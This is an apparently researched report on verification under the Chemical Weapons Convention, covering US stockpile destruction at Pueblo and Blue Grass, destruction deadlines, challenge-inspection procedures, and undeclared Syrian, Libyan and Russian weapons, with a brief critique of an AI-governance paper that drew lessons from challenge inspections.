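At its Pueblo and Blue Grass depots, the United States gave inspectors unimpeded access to the whole chemical store, which was a fenced part of each base, and kept control of everything outside it. The OPCW's *Report by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2019) records that hosts at Pueblo, in Colorado, told visiting representatives of the Council that the depot had 1,136 structures. The declared chemical area had 102 igloos, 78 of which contained mustard shells. Inspectors could enter all 102, and had done so on 24 inspections since 1997, but routine inspection gave them no reason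 to enter the rest of the depot. Blue Grass also had other military work on the same land.

Inspectors needed samples to confirm what was inside a rocket. They could attach a tamper-evident tag to any munition they chose, and the state then had to let them have a sample from it before destruction ended. Sampling often waited until the weapon reached the destruction plant, where workers had the equipment to open it. So for some years the OPCW had verified the number of weapons but still relied partly on the state's word about their contents.

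A small random sample is more likely to reveal a large fraud than a small one. If one rocket in ten held water instead of sarin, inspectors who tagged 20 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one fake. If only one in a hundred was fake, their chance would fall to 18 per cent. But a government had little to gain from such a small substitution, and it would have had to get the fakes through a plant where inspectors watched the agent being drained and tested.

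### Preparing the destruction plant

Each state could choose how to destroy its weapons, but it could not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. All three had been common ways of getting rid of unwanted munitions. The method had to make the munition permanently unusable and turn the chemical into something unsuitable for weapons in an essentially irreversible way.

The state had to hand over technical drawings of the plant, including its pipes and instruments, along with temperatures, flow rates, operating manuals, safety plans and a description of the inspectors' living quarters. The Secretariat used this material to plan the inspection before the plant opened, following the timetable below.

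| Minimum notice | What happened |
|---|---|
| 270 days before destruction began | The Secretariat sent the state a draft inspection plan |
| 240 days | Inspectors made a first visit to the plant |
| 180 days | The Executive Council finished reviewing the plan |
| 60 days | Inspectors gained access to install and test their instruments and make a final engineering check |
| 4 hours before each shipment left the store | The state told the team leader in writing what was coming |

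If any member of the Executive Council objected to a plan, the Council had to consult the state. Because these talks took place before operations started, the two sides could settle most disagreements about cameras, sampling points and access in writing. Without such an agreement, inspectors have to settle these disagreements when they arrive at a working factory.

### One rocket's route through Blue Grass

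The first rockets filled with sarin (military code GB) reached Blue Grass in the early 1960s, according to the U.S. Army's *GB rockets transported for destruction*. Crews began taking them to the destruction plant some sixty years later, in June 2022 (U.S. Army, *BGCA supports delivery of final GB rockets*).

A rocket left its igloo on a pallet inside a sealed transport container. Inspectors had written notice of the type and number of weapons on the truck, and of any that carried their tags. When the container arrived, they checked its contents against the notice. Captions to official footage of the plant, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, describe what came next:

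1. Workers tested the air in the container for leaking sarin, then opened it and unpacked the rockets.
2. They put each rocket through a scanner, which produced an image much like an X-ray, to look for leaks inside.
3. A conveyor carried the rocket into a blast-proof room. A machine cut through its firing tube and then cut the warhead from the motor, while robots held the pieces.
4. In a second blast-proof room, another machine punched holes in the warhead and drained the sarin.
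5. A robot sealed the empty warhead in a metal container and labelled it.

The plant mixed the sarin with a caustic solution, which broke it down into a liquid called hydrolysate. Staff tested the liquid to confirm that the agent was gone. The Annex gave inspectors the right to monitor these tests and to receive their own samples. They could also check the holding area, the type and number of weapons going in, the process itself, its end-products and the mutilation of the metal parts. They could use data from the plant's own instruments if it recorded what they needed and they could authenticate it.

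The OPCW normally had five inspectors each at Blue Grass and Pueblo, working around the clock in six-week rotations with DTRA escorts, according to *DTRA Accomplishes Chemical Weapons Treaty Mission during COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gardner, 2021). Because of the pandemic, teams shrank to four, rotations grew to eight weeks, and inspectors worked on site only by day and followed the night shift over a video link. Destruction continued, but this is weak evidence that remote monitoring could have replaced the inspectors, because they already knew the plants and were still on site every day.

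Inspection continued after a rocket was drained, because parts of a chemical munition also count as chemical weapons. Tankers took the hydrolysate to a waste plant at Port Arthur, Texas. The rocket motors went to an army depot at Anniston, Alabama, where workers destroyed them in a static detonation chamber, an electrically heated steel vessel in which explosives detonate or burn. In its draft annual report for 2022, the OPCW (2023) records that it verified the destruction at both places. Rockets that were leaking or otherwise unsuitable for the cutting machines went into a larger chamber at Blue Grass.

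The last M55 was destroyed on 7 July 2023. The Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention inspection a success* reported that inspectors, again with DTRA escorts, made their final visit to the igloos on 9 August and confirmed that no chemical munitions remained. Under the Annex, the Secretariat then ended its inspections of the store and removed any instruments it had left there.

The drained warheads still contained traces of nerve agent. The OPCW (2025) reports that it no longer counted them towards the stockpile but sent inspectors every quarter in 2024 to check on their disposal. Workers destroyed the last one on 11 September 2025. In June 2026, the Army formally closed the unit that had guarded the store, according to *Blue Grass Chemical Activity cases colors after historic zero-fail mission* (Lobos, 2026).

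### The timetable and "levelling out"

The Annex sorts chemical weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin. Category 2 covers weapons based on any other chemical, and Category 3 covers empty munitions and specialised equipment. States had to destroy everything in Categories 2 and 3 within five years, in equal yearly portions. They had to destroy at least 1 per cent of their Category 1 weapons by the end of year three, 20 per cent by year five, 45 per cent by year seven and all of them by year ten.

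The deadlines for destroying chemical weapons were counted from April 1997, when the treaty took effect, regardless of when a state joined. Russia became a member that December, so it had seven fewer months to meet them.

The timetable's stated aims included "undiminished security" for each state while it disarmed and the "levelling out" of stockpiles. A state that destroyed its weapons faster than its rival could be at a disadvantage partway through. The slow start helped reduce this risk and gave states time to learn how to run the destruction plants. After seven years a state could still have 55 per cent of its arsenal, so if it caught a rival cheating, it could stop with more than half its weapons left.

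Levelling out is harder to see in the numbers. The table shows the timetable applied to stocks of 40,000 and 28,000 tonnes, close to what Russia and the United States declared.

| Deadline | Minimum destroyed | Left of 40,000 tonnes | Left of 28,000 tonnes | Gap (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, April 1997 | 0% | 40,000 | 28,000 | 12,000 |
| Year 3, April 2000 | 1% | 39,600 | 27,720 | 11,880 |
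| Year 5, April 2002 | 20% | 32,000 | 22,400 | 9,600 |
| Year 7, April 2004 | 45% | 22,000 | 15,400 | 6,600 |
| Year 10, April 2007 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both states destroy equal percentages of their stockpiles, the gap in tonnes shrinks, but the larger arsenal remains 1.43 times the size of the smaller one until both are gone. The imbalance was much worse for a small possessor. A state that started with 1,000 tonnes would have had 550 left after seven years, while the largest holder would have had 22,000. France's failed proposal of 1987 was a response to this problem.

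Levelling the two large arsenals would have required Russia to destroy 12,000 tonnes before the United States destroyed any. Russia would have been disarming alone, and it was the country least able to pay. Equal percentages were easier to agree on because both sides gave up the same share at the same time. The Annex's rules on production plants, which are in FAS's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities And Its Verification*, come closer to levelling. Members were to agree how much production capacity could remain at the end of year eight, and a state with more than that had to destroy the excess first.

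Tonnage is also only a rough measure of military strength. In 2009 the United States told the Executive Council that it had destroyed over 59 per cent of its chemical weapons but over 96 per cent of its nerve agent, according to Scoop's *Statement to the Executive Council Organization*. It had left much of its mustard agent until later. A state that destroyed its mustard agent first could have reported the same overall percentage while keeping its deadliest weapons.

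Neither large possessor kept to the timetable. By the middle of 2007 the United States had destroyed about 45 per cent of its stock and Russia a little over a fifth. The gap between their remaining stocks had grown since the start to roughly 16,000 tonnes. The United States kept destroying its weapons and was helping to pay for Russia's programme. The imbalance had little effect, although Cold War negotiators had worried that one arising partway through destruction would be dangerous.

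### The missed deadlines

The Annex let a state ask for more time if it could not finish by 29 April 2007. It had to apply at least a year in advance, explain the delay and submit a detailed plan. The Conference of the States Parties then decided, on the Executive Council's recommendation. The extension had to be as short as possible and could not run beyond 29 April 2012, fifteen years after the treaty took effect. A state granted an extension also had to report to the Council every 90 days.

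Russia and the United States each received the full five-year extension, and both missed the new deadline too. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) says the United States got two five-year extensions, which moved its deadline to September 2023. But the Annex allows only five years in total, so no further extension was lawful after April 2012.

On 1 December 2011, before the final deadline passed, the Conference adopted a decision that applied to Russia, the United States and Libya, which had all fallen behind. They had to continue destroying their weapons and let other members observe the work more closely. Each had to invite the Council's chairperson, the Director-General and a delegation of Council members to visit its destruction plants and meet officials in the capital, and members of parliament if possible. The Director-General also had to report to the Council on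 overall progress. The OPCW (2024) records that the Council was still considering such reports in October 2023, three months after the last declared weapon was destroyed.

The Council made political visits in addition to the inspections. The OPCW noted that the 2017 delegation to Blue Grass, an American plant that was running late, included a Russian representative. The 2019 visit to Pueblo was limited to 15 visitors, who toured the plant, questioned its managers and met a commission of local citizens before going on to Washington. The chairperson urged the United States not to overrun again, and the Director-General mentioned complaints about how long the work was taking.

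Most of the American delay came from a dispute over how to destroy the weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of the stockpile in 1986, and the Army began burning it on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific in 1990, before there was a treaty. By 2012 it had finished there and at six sites on the mainland, according to the U.S. Department of War's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations*. Only Pueblo and Blue Grass remained, with about a tenth of the original tonnage. People living near them did not want incinerators. In 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to look for alternatives, and the Pentagon chose neutralisation for the two sites in 2002 and 2003. Construction at Blue Grass began in 2006 and took nine years. In 2011 X-rays showed that the mustard in many of the depot's shells had solidified, so the main plant could not drain them and the site needed a detonation chamber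 as well.

Russia struggled to pay for destroying its weapons. It did not open its first large destruction plant, at Gorny on the lower Volga, until December 2002, by which time it should already have destroyed a fifth of its stock. Other governments cared more about getting rid of the weapons than about punishing Russia for being late, and several helped to pay. Germany supported the plant at Gorny and another at Kambarka. The United States spent about $1 billion on one at Shchuchye, near the border with Kazakhstan, where Britain and Canada also contributed. American officials had the right to audit how Russia used what they had paid for. The donors met regularly to coordinate, and Scoop's *Cablegate*, an American diplomatic cable, describes one meeting in September 2007, chaired by a Dutch official. Russia still paid most of the cost itself, and destroyed its last declared munition on 27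 September 2017.

Russia and the United States broke a central obligation and received visits instead of penalties, which critics could call weak enforcement. Rozei reports that American officials worried that Iran, Syria and Russia would cite the delay as evidence of hypocrisy. But Russia and the United States still let inspectors in. The OPCW went on counting the late weapons in their declared bunkers, and both governments could show that they were spending heavily to destroy them. The lack of penalties would have been harder to justify if either had refused access.

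### The final figures

The eight possessor states were Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and a country, widely understood to be South Korea, that the OPCW calls only "a State Party" because it asked not to be named. Albania finished in 2007, the unnamed state in 2008 and India in 2009. NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, notes that India finished ahead of its deadline. Syria's declared chemicals had been destroyed by January 2016. Libya completed its destruction programme around the end of 2017. Iraq dealt with the last remnants of its old arsenal in 2018, and the United States was the last of the eight to finish.

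The states with chemical arsenals declared a total of 70,494 tonnes of Category 1 weapons, 1,811 tonnes of Category 2 and 417,833 Category 3 items. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 27,770, together more than nine-tenths of the tonnage. The OPCW verified the destruction of everything declared except 2.9 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals, which states withdrew for permitted purposes such as research.

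These figures cover only declared weapons. The OPCW calculated its 100 per cent from governments' own declarations, so a state that had left 1,000 tonnes off its list would have received the same score. Likewise, the empty igloos at Blue Grass prove that the declared rockets are gone, but they are not evidence about bunkers that a government never declared. Finding those would have been left to challenge inspections or other countries' intelligence services.

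Fourteen states also declared a total of 97 plants that had made chemical weapons. More states declared plants than stockpiles because members had to declare any plant that had operated since 1946, even if they no longer had any weapons. Within 90 days of joining, a state had to disable its plants by disconnecting the equipment, blocking the pipes with metal plates and cutting off road and rail access for heavy transport. Inspectors then had 30 days to visit each plant and confirm that it was inactive. The plant had to stay inactive until the state demolished or converted it. By the end of 2023, the OPCW's Director-General had certified 74 plants as destroyed and 23 as converted to permitted uses.

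Inspectors could still visit converted plants. They visited two in Libya in 2024, after fighting and insecurity had prevented visits there and in Iraq in 2023. They also visited a former production plant in Russia in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Destruction cost far more than planned. In 2019 American officials expected to spend about $36 billion in all, or about $1.3 million per tonne of agent, not counting storage and emergency planning. Blue Grass was the most expensive site for its size. Its expected final cost of $6.5 billion works out to nearly $14 million per tonne, or about $64,000 per munition.

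Inspecting the destruction took far fewer people than carrying it out. In 2022 the OPCW spent 4,069 inspector-days at American destruction plants, or about 11 people on duty every day of the year, while the Pueblo plant alone had over 1,500 workers. Even so, this was more than half of all the OPCW's inspection work that year, for just 371 tonnes of agent. Possessor states had to pay for inspecting their own weapons as well as destroying them, unless the Executive Council decided otherwise.

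By 2024 the time inspectors spent at destruction plants had fallen to 163 inspector-days. Much of the remaining weapons work concerned munitions left over from earlier wars, which were not counted in the stockpile totals. Nineteen states had declared 157,445 old chemical weapons made before 1946, and about 78 per cent of these had been disposed of. China had declared 153,677 chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned there, and Japan had disposed of 118,620 of them by the end of the year. Farmers and builders in Europe and China are still digging up more munitions.

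## Can inspectors enter a military site that was never declared?

Inspectors can legally enter a military site that was never declared. Article IX of the Convention gives every member the right to demand an inspection of "any facility or location" under another member's control, and the accused government may not refuse. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over this procedure, called a challenge inspection, for most of the 1980s. No member is known to have requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, so the evidence about how it would work comes from the treaty text, exercises, and cases in which governments chose not to request one.

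### From the request to the gate

The procedure is in Part X of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives in full. One state can start a challenge inspection alone by writing to the Executive Council and the Director-General. It names the country to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), and the size and type of the site. It must also explain which obligation it thinks the other state has broken and supply the information behind its suspicion. It names an observer, who travels to the site and watches on its behalf. The inspectors may not be citizens of either country.

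The accusing state can leave the site's location out of its request and withhold it until the Director-General has to pass it on, at least 12 hours before the inspection team lands. A Council member friendly to the accused government could therefore warn it that inspectors were coming, but might not know which site they would visit.

The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Stopping the inspection requires 31 votes, three-quarters of all 41 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let it go ahead. Under China's rejected proposal, the Council would have had to approve each request, and an abstention would have had the same effect as a vote against the inspection.

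The main clock starts when the team reaches the point of entry.

| Time | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the host and the Council exactly where the site is |
| Hour 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| Hour 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Hour 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
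| Hour 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter, where inspectors begin watching the exits |
| Hour 108 | Inspectors get access inside |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The perimeter is the boundary of the area to be inspected. The accusing state must draw it at least 10 metres outside any building and may not run it through an existing security fence. A host that objects can propose a different perimeter, but it must contain the whole of the original. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the law student Greengarden expects that Syria would have offered a much narrower perimeter, which the Convention doesn't allow. A wider perimeter can help the host because it keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings in the first days and gives them more ground to search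 in the same 84 hours. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's perimeter stands.

While they negotiate, inspectors can work in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the site. They may film the exits, take air and soil samples, and inspect departing vehicles, although the host can limit what they see inside the vehicles. They may not search people or private passenger cars leaving the site, or anybody entering it.

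A cheating host would have some time to remove evidence. It doesn't have to start recording departures until 24 hours after learning the location, and inspectors may not reach the gates for up to 48 hours. The procedure is therefore much better suited to finding an arsenal of military size than a small one. An artillery shell filled with mustard weighs about 45 kilograms and holds roughly five kilograms of agent, so one tonne of agent fills about 200 shells, which fit on a single lorry. A thousand tonnes would fill about 200,000 shells, or about 450 lorry loads of 20 tonnes each. An army could hardly move that many shells in a day or two without being detected by satellite, and it would need somewhere to put them.

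The timetable is shorter for sites that a state has already declared. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and for most of these sites the briefing before entry may last no more than three hours.

### What the host may hide

Once inside, the team works under managed access, the system that British officials had tested in their practice inspections. Under Part X, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may take whatever measures it needs to protect national security, but may not use them to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

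As well as removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors pick buildings at random, a host may:

- turn off instruments that display data;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the Schedules, or the products they break down into, are present or absent;
- apply random selection to the contents of a building;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

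The host can also suggest methods that are not on the list. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive procedures they think acceptable, and may not collect information that clearly has nothing to do with the suspicion.

A full analysis of a swab from a workbench might reveal the recipe for a rocket fuel or a radar-absorbing paint. Under managed access, the yes-or-no rule makes sampling more acceptable to the host by limiting the test to reporting whether it has found a chemical on the Schedules. But the restricted test would miss weapons made from unlisted chemicals, such as chlorine or, before 2020, the Novichok agents.

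Nobody at the site has the authority to decide whether the host has done enough. The team sends the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The final report must set out the facts and assess how much access and cooperation the host gave. The Executive Council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If the right was abused, the Council can consider making the accusing state pay some of the cost.

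### A hypothetical depot

Suppose Country A suspects that Country B keeps mustard shells at an undeclared ammunition depot with 60 bunkers. B has no chemical weapons, but a workshop and four of the bunkers contain secret radar-jamming equipment.

B receives the coordinates at 6 p.m. on Monday, and the team lands at 6 a.m. the next day. Overnight the depot's staff lock up papers, log off computers and cover the jammers. B objects that the requested perimeter passes too close to the workshop windows and proposes one 200 metres further out. By Wednesday evening the inspectors are at the fence, sampling the air and filming the gates. If B uses all the time the treaty allows, the inspectors will not get inside until 6 p.m. on Saturday, and they must leave by 6 a.m. the following Wednesday.

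At the briefing, B marks the workshop and the four bunkers as sensitive on a map. The two sides agree that the inspectors may choose 15 of the 60 bunkers at random. In an ordinary bunker, the inspectors can examine the shells closely. The OPCW trains inspectors to use ultrasound, which can help distinguish a shell filled with liquid from one filled with solid explosive.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many bunkers would contain chemical shells if B were lying. With ten such bunkers, a random choice of 15 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. With three, the chance would be 59 per cent, and with one only 25 per cent. If A's intelligence points to a particular bunker, the inspectors can improve their chances by asking to see it.

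Suppose one of their choices is a bunker that holds jammers. B could let one inspector look at the covered shapes from the doorway, then lift the corner of a cover to show a cable socket. A floor swab, tested only for Schedule chemicals, comes back negative. The inspectors might also ask for the bunker's safety records, because anyone storing mustard needs masks, leak detectors and decontamination supplies. No single check is conclusive, but the combined results would be hard to explain if the bunker were full of mustard shells.

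The inspectors could reasonably report that they found no sign of a large chemical stockpile. But B has still lost some secrecy, because the team and A's observer now know that the depot holds secret electronic equipment, roughly how large it is and which buildings it is in. If B had refused any look at the workshop, the inspectors would have had to report the refusal, and A would still be suspicious.

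### The American exceptions

In October 1998 Congress passed the law that applies the Convention inside the United States. It lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility after finding that the inspection may threaten national security. It also bars sending samples taken in the country to laboratories abroad, a condition the Senate had already attached to its consent to ratification in 1997.

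The president's power to refuse an inspection is hard to reconcile with the treaty. Part X lets a host restrict what inspectors see for reasons of national security, but the host must still admit them to the site. The Convention forbids reservations to its articles, and under general international law a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. The statute also gives other countries a precedent and makes it awkward for Washington to insist that they have no right to refuse, even if, as a defender of the law might argue, any government would turn away an inspection it thought truly dangerous, with or without a statute.

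The American bar on exporting samples makes an inspection's result less convincing. The OPCW can analyse samples on the spot in a portable laboratory or send them to designated laboratories in different countries. In the United States, it could use only the portable laboratory or an American one. A clean result from an American laboratory would do little to reassure countries that distrusted Washington enough to demand an inspection.

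The treaty also raised a constitutional dispute, mainly over the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. Under the 1998 law, if an owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can seek an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, so they have to show a judge probable cause. A foreign government's suspicion might fall short of that, especially if its evidence is secret. The law professor John Yoo also argued that international inspectors would be exercising federal power without having been appointed as the Constitution requires. Supporters of the treaty replied that the inspectors would only gather facts, and that any coercion would come from American officials.

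These arguments concern private property more than military bases. For the armed forces, the important exception is the president's power to refuse.

American bases nevertheless prepare to let inspectors in. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which supplied the escorts at Blue Grass, runs the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program. Its specialists help bases and defence contractors work out what a visitor could learn from a site and how to protect that information. A base may get as little as 12 hours' warning, so its commander has to know in advance which rooms need covering and who will answer questions. Greengarden cites a trial challenge inspection in the United States in 2001 and a test of the treaty procedures at Joint Base Charleston, South Carolina, which a military news service described in February 2019.

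### Practising for an inspection that never comes

According to Tucker, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland have also held trials, some with OPCW staff taking part. India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed rivals, and their participation suggests that even armed forces with many secrets can at least plan for inspections.

At Tucker's 2002 workshop, 28 experts worked through an inspection of a large chemical complex in an invented country. In the scenario, the United States requested the inspection in a letter to the Director-General, and the Council did not have enough votes to block it. The OPCW then had to move 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that flew there from Amsterdam had only ten seats each per flight, and no charter or military aircraft was available. The OPCW also had to cut back on routine industrial inspections to pay for the mission.

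Transport was still a problem two decades later. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) asks members for help with aircraft and flight clearances. Of the 193 members, 51 had not designated a point of entry by the end of May 2025, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Three-quarters of members had issued or promised two-year visas, or required none. All of these are treaty obligations. A missing visa could delay an inspection that needs to happen quickly to be useful.

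The Secretariat still trains people. In the year before the update, 16 people took part in a workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, and 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia. But inspectors normally leave after seven years at most, so many who train for a challenge inspection leave before a later team might need them. In November 2024 members allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, which has helped.

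A shortage of money is now a more serious threat. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported on 23 November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. Under Part X, a state may ask the Secretariat, before submitting a request, whether it can act on it immediately, and a government considering a challenge inspection that December would have had good reason to do so.

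### The requests nobody made

The OPCW update states that by July 2025 no member had requested a challenge inspection, or an investigation of alleged use under the corresponding formal procedure. No request for a challenge inspection had become public by the end of November 2026, even though there had been suspicions of violations.

The United States accused Iran of breaking the Convention soon after both had joined. In 2000 it alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and had several thousand tonnes of agent, as Greengarden recounts. Iran denied it. By the calculation above, an arsenal of that size would have been very hard to move before inspectors arrived, so Iran looks like the kind of case the negotiators designed challenge inspections for. In January 2002 John Bolton, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that such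 inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve these concerns, but the United States still did not request one.

One likely reason is that a request must include the information behind the suspicion. Iran sat on the Council in 2002, and evidence sent to the Council might expose a spy or reveal what American satellites could see. Another is retaliation. Cuba had already accused the United States of violating the Convention at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and Iran or a friend of Iran could have demanded an inspection of an American site. Washington may also have doubted its own evidence, and an inspection that found nothing would be more embarrassing than a mistaken accusation in a speech.

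A clean inspection might not even convince the accuser that its rival is complying. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that another is cheating, and thinks inspectors would have a 50 per cent chance of finding the evidence if it is. If they find nothing, the accuser should still be about 67 per cent sure, even though the inspection would have publicly cleared its rival.

The case for requesting an inspection was strongest in Syria in April 2018. After a chlorine attack at Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, including a research centre at Barzah near Damascus. Greengarden argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. They were confident enough of their intelligence to fire 76 missiles at Barzah, so they could have given the OPCW its coordinates. He counts twelve Council members who had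 condemned Syria and supported the strikes, enough to deny opponents the 31 votes needed to block an inspection.

The OPCW's Council had, however, ordered inspections of Barzah twice a year from 2016, and the two in 2017 found no banned activity. The first took place more than five weeks after the Secretariat notified Syria, because Syria asked for a delay on security grounds, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less time, but Syria could still have claimed that it couldn't guarantee the team's safety, and the treaty gives inspectors no way to force entry. If Syria had refused outright, the members would have had to decide how to punish it, and Russia could have vetoed any serious measure in the Security Council.

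Syria's allies could also have objected on legal grounds. China, Iran and Russia have maintained that a state must exhaust bilateral and multilateral consultations before it can request a challenge inspection. The European Union reads Article IX differently. Under the article, members "should, whenever possible" try to clarify matters first, but this is without prejudice to their right to request an inspection. Earlier drafts used "shall", and the change to a weaker word supports the European reading. The dispute would still have used up time and goodwill.

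Russia is the hardest case, because it has a large army, nuclear weapons and a veto. *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, called for an OPCW investigation in Russia that would include suspected weapons facilities. Five European governments had just accused Moscow of killing Navalny, the opposition leader, with epibatidine, a frog poison. In the brief, Andrea Stricker complains that OPCW members had so far done little more than issue statements, ask Russia for explanations and exclude it from a leading role in the Council.

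On 5 March 2026 the five governments (France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain) asked for another explanation under paragraph 4 of Article IX, which lets a member ask the Council to obtain clarification from another member. Russia replied eight days later, and France returned to the subject in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). Ukraine had also avoided the challenge procedure. In July 2025 it asked the Council for a new body to gather evidence of Russian chemical attacks and identify those responsible, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*.

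Caution about Russia is understandable, because a challenge inspection there would have serious political consequences and little chance of finding anything unless the accusers knew of a large facility. An assassin needs only a tiny quantity of poison, which a laboratory could move or destroy long before hour 108. Epibatidine is not on the Schedules, so a swab tested only for Schedule chemicals would not reveal it. For attacks in Ukraine, investigators can collect samples and interview victims there without Russia's permission.

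Governments took the same first step with Sudan in 2026, after reports that its army had built up a secret stock of chlorine and tested chlorine bombs. *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that several members asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX and that the OPCW offered technical help. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that on 24 November the members chose a new African group for the Executive Council that did not include Sudan. Sudan has neither Russia's power nor its veto, so fear of a great power cannot fully explain the lack of requests.

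Part of the reason is probably that gentler methods are available. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain, often because the government asked for help. These missions carry no formal accusation against the host, and members can adapt each one to the case. But they mostly depend on the host's consent or on a political decision in The Hague. The Secretariat cannot start an investigation on its own initiative, as the Director-General told the Council in October 2025.

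### Does the unused right deter anyone?

The argument for deterrence is that a government planning a secret arsenal cannot be sure nobody will ever ask to inspect it. The government therefore has to keep the programme small or be ready to move it, and both make the weapons less useful. Deterrence may have failed with Iran, Syria and Russia, but those cases don't disprove the argument, because a government that considered cheating and decided against it would leave nothing to count.

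The opposing view is that the right no longer has any practical force. A threat deters only if the target believes that someone might carry it out. If a government sees a 1 per cent chance of a request and a 50 per cent chance that inspectors would then succeed, it faces a 0.5 per cent risk of exposure. Each serious accusation that ends without a request gives it reason to lower its estimate of the chance of one. Tucker recorded this worry in 2002, when the procedure had gone unused for five years. He also argued, in a passage that Greengarden quotes, that the accuser's burden of proof would grow the longer the procedure went unused.

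The second view is better supported for small programmes, which inspectors might well miss even if sent. The right to request an inspection probably still deters states from hiding a large arsenal, because a state that found one by satellite could have inspectors at the fence within days. It is hard to tell how much of that deterrence comes from the inspectors and how much from the satellite.

This makes a common claim in the AI literature look too strong. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare five security arrangements to draw lessons for AI. They list the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections among the verification powers that have played "crucial roles" in the agreements' effectiveness, but do not mention that nobody had ever used that authority.

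The claim that challenge inspections were "crucial" is false if it means that they caught violators or cleared innocent states. The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared arsenals through routine inspections. The authority to conduct challenge inspections may have deterred violations, but Wasil and colleagues offer no evidence that it did. The claim is easiest to defend as one about the negotiations, since some states might not have joined without a right to inspect undeclared sites. Even this is uncertain, because the demand for that right also delayed the talks for years.

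Their description of the procedure also makes the OPCW sound more powerful than it is. They write that it can send inspectors to any member state to search for evidence of banned production, and that a member asks the Council to launch a challenge inspection. In fact, individual governments initiate these inspections, and the Council decides only whether to stop them. Wasil and colleagues suggest challenge inspections as one way to verify an AI agreement. The Convention shows that nearly every government will agree by treaty to accept them, but none has yet had to open an undeclared military site as a result.

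## What did the inspections miss?

Inspectors verified the destruction of every stockpile that governments declared, but some governments left weapons out of their declarations. Libya and Syria hid chemical munitions, and inspectors saw them only after rebels had overthrown the rulers responsible. Russia never declared the Novichok nerve agents, and Western governments blame Russia for two poisonings with them. The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration for years, but it raised no public alarm about Libya's or Russia's.

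### Checking a list and proving that it is complete

Inspectors cannot prove that a state has declared all its weapons, because they cannot search every barracks, cave and warehouse in the country. Instead, they look for contradictions in the state's account of its past.

The usual method is a material balance. Suppose import records show that a state bought 500 tonnes of a sarin ingredient. The state declares that it has 380 tonnes left, used 80 in tests and lost 40 in a leak. These amounts add up to 500, but inspectors can weigh only the 380 tonnes, so they look for evidence of the other two amounts. Test logs should show how many bombs the air force filled, and soil under a leak of that size should still contain traces. If the bombs in the logs used only 30 tonnes, the state still has to explain the other 50.

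If a government has burned its records, or says it has, inspectors have a gap in the evidence but no proof of a hidden stock. Honest records also contain mistakes. An error of 1 per cent comes to about 400 tonnes in a programme the size of Russia's and 13 tonnes in one the size of Syria's. The French government once considered 1,000 tonnes the smallest stockpile of military value, but 13 tonnes is more than enough to attack towns.

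### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention under threat of attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed what the United States estimated to be more than 1,000 people. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied involvement and blamed rebels, according to RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. While the United States prepared air strikes, it agreed with Russia that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria acceded to the Convention on 14 September, and two weeks later the UN Security Council made the plan binding in Resolution 2118.

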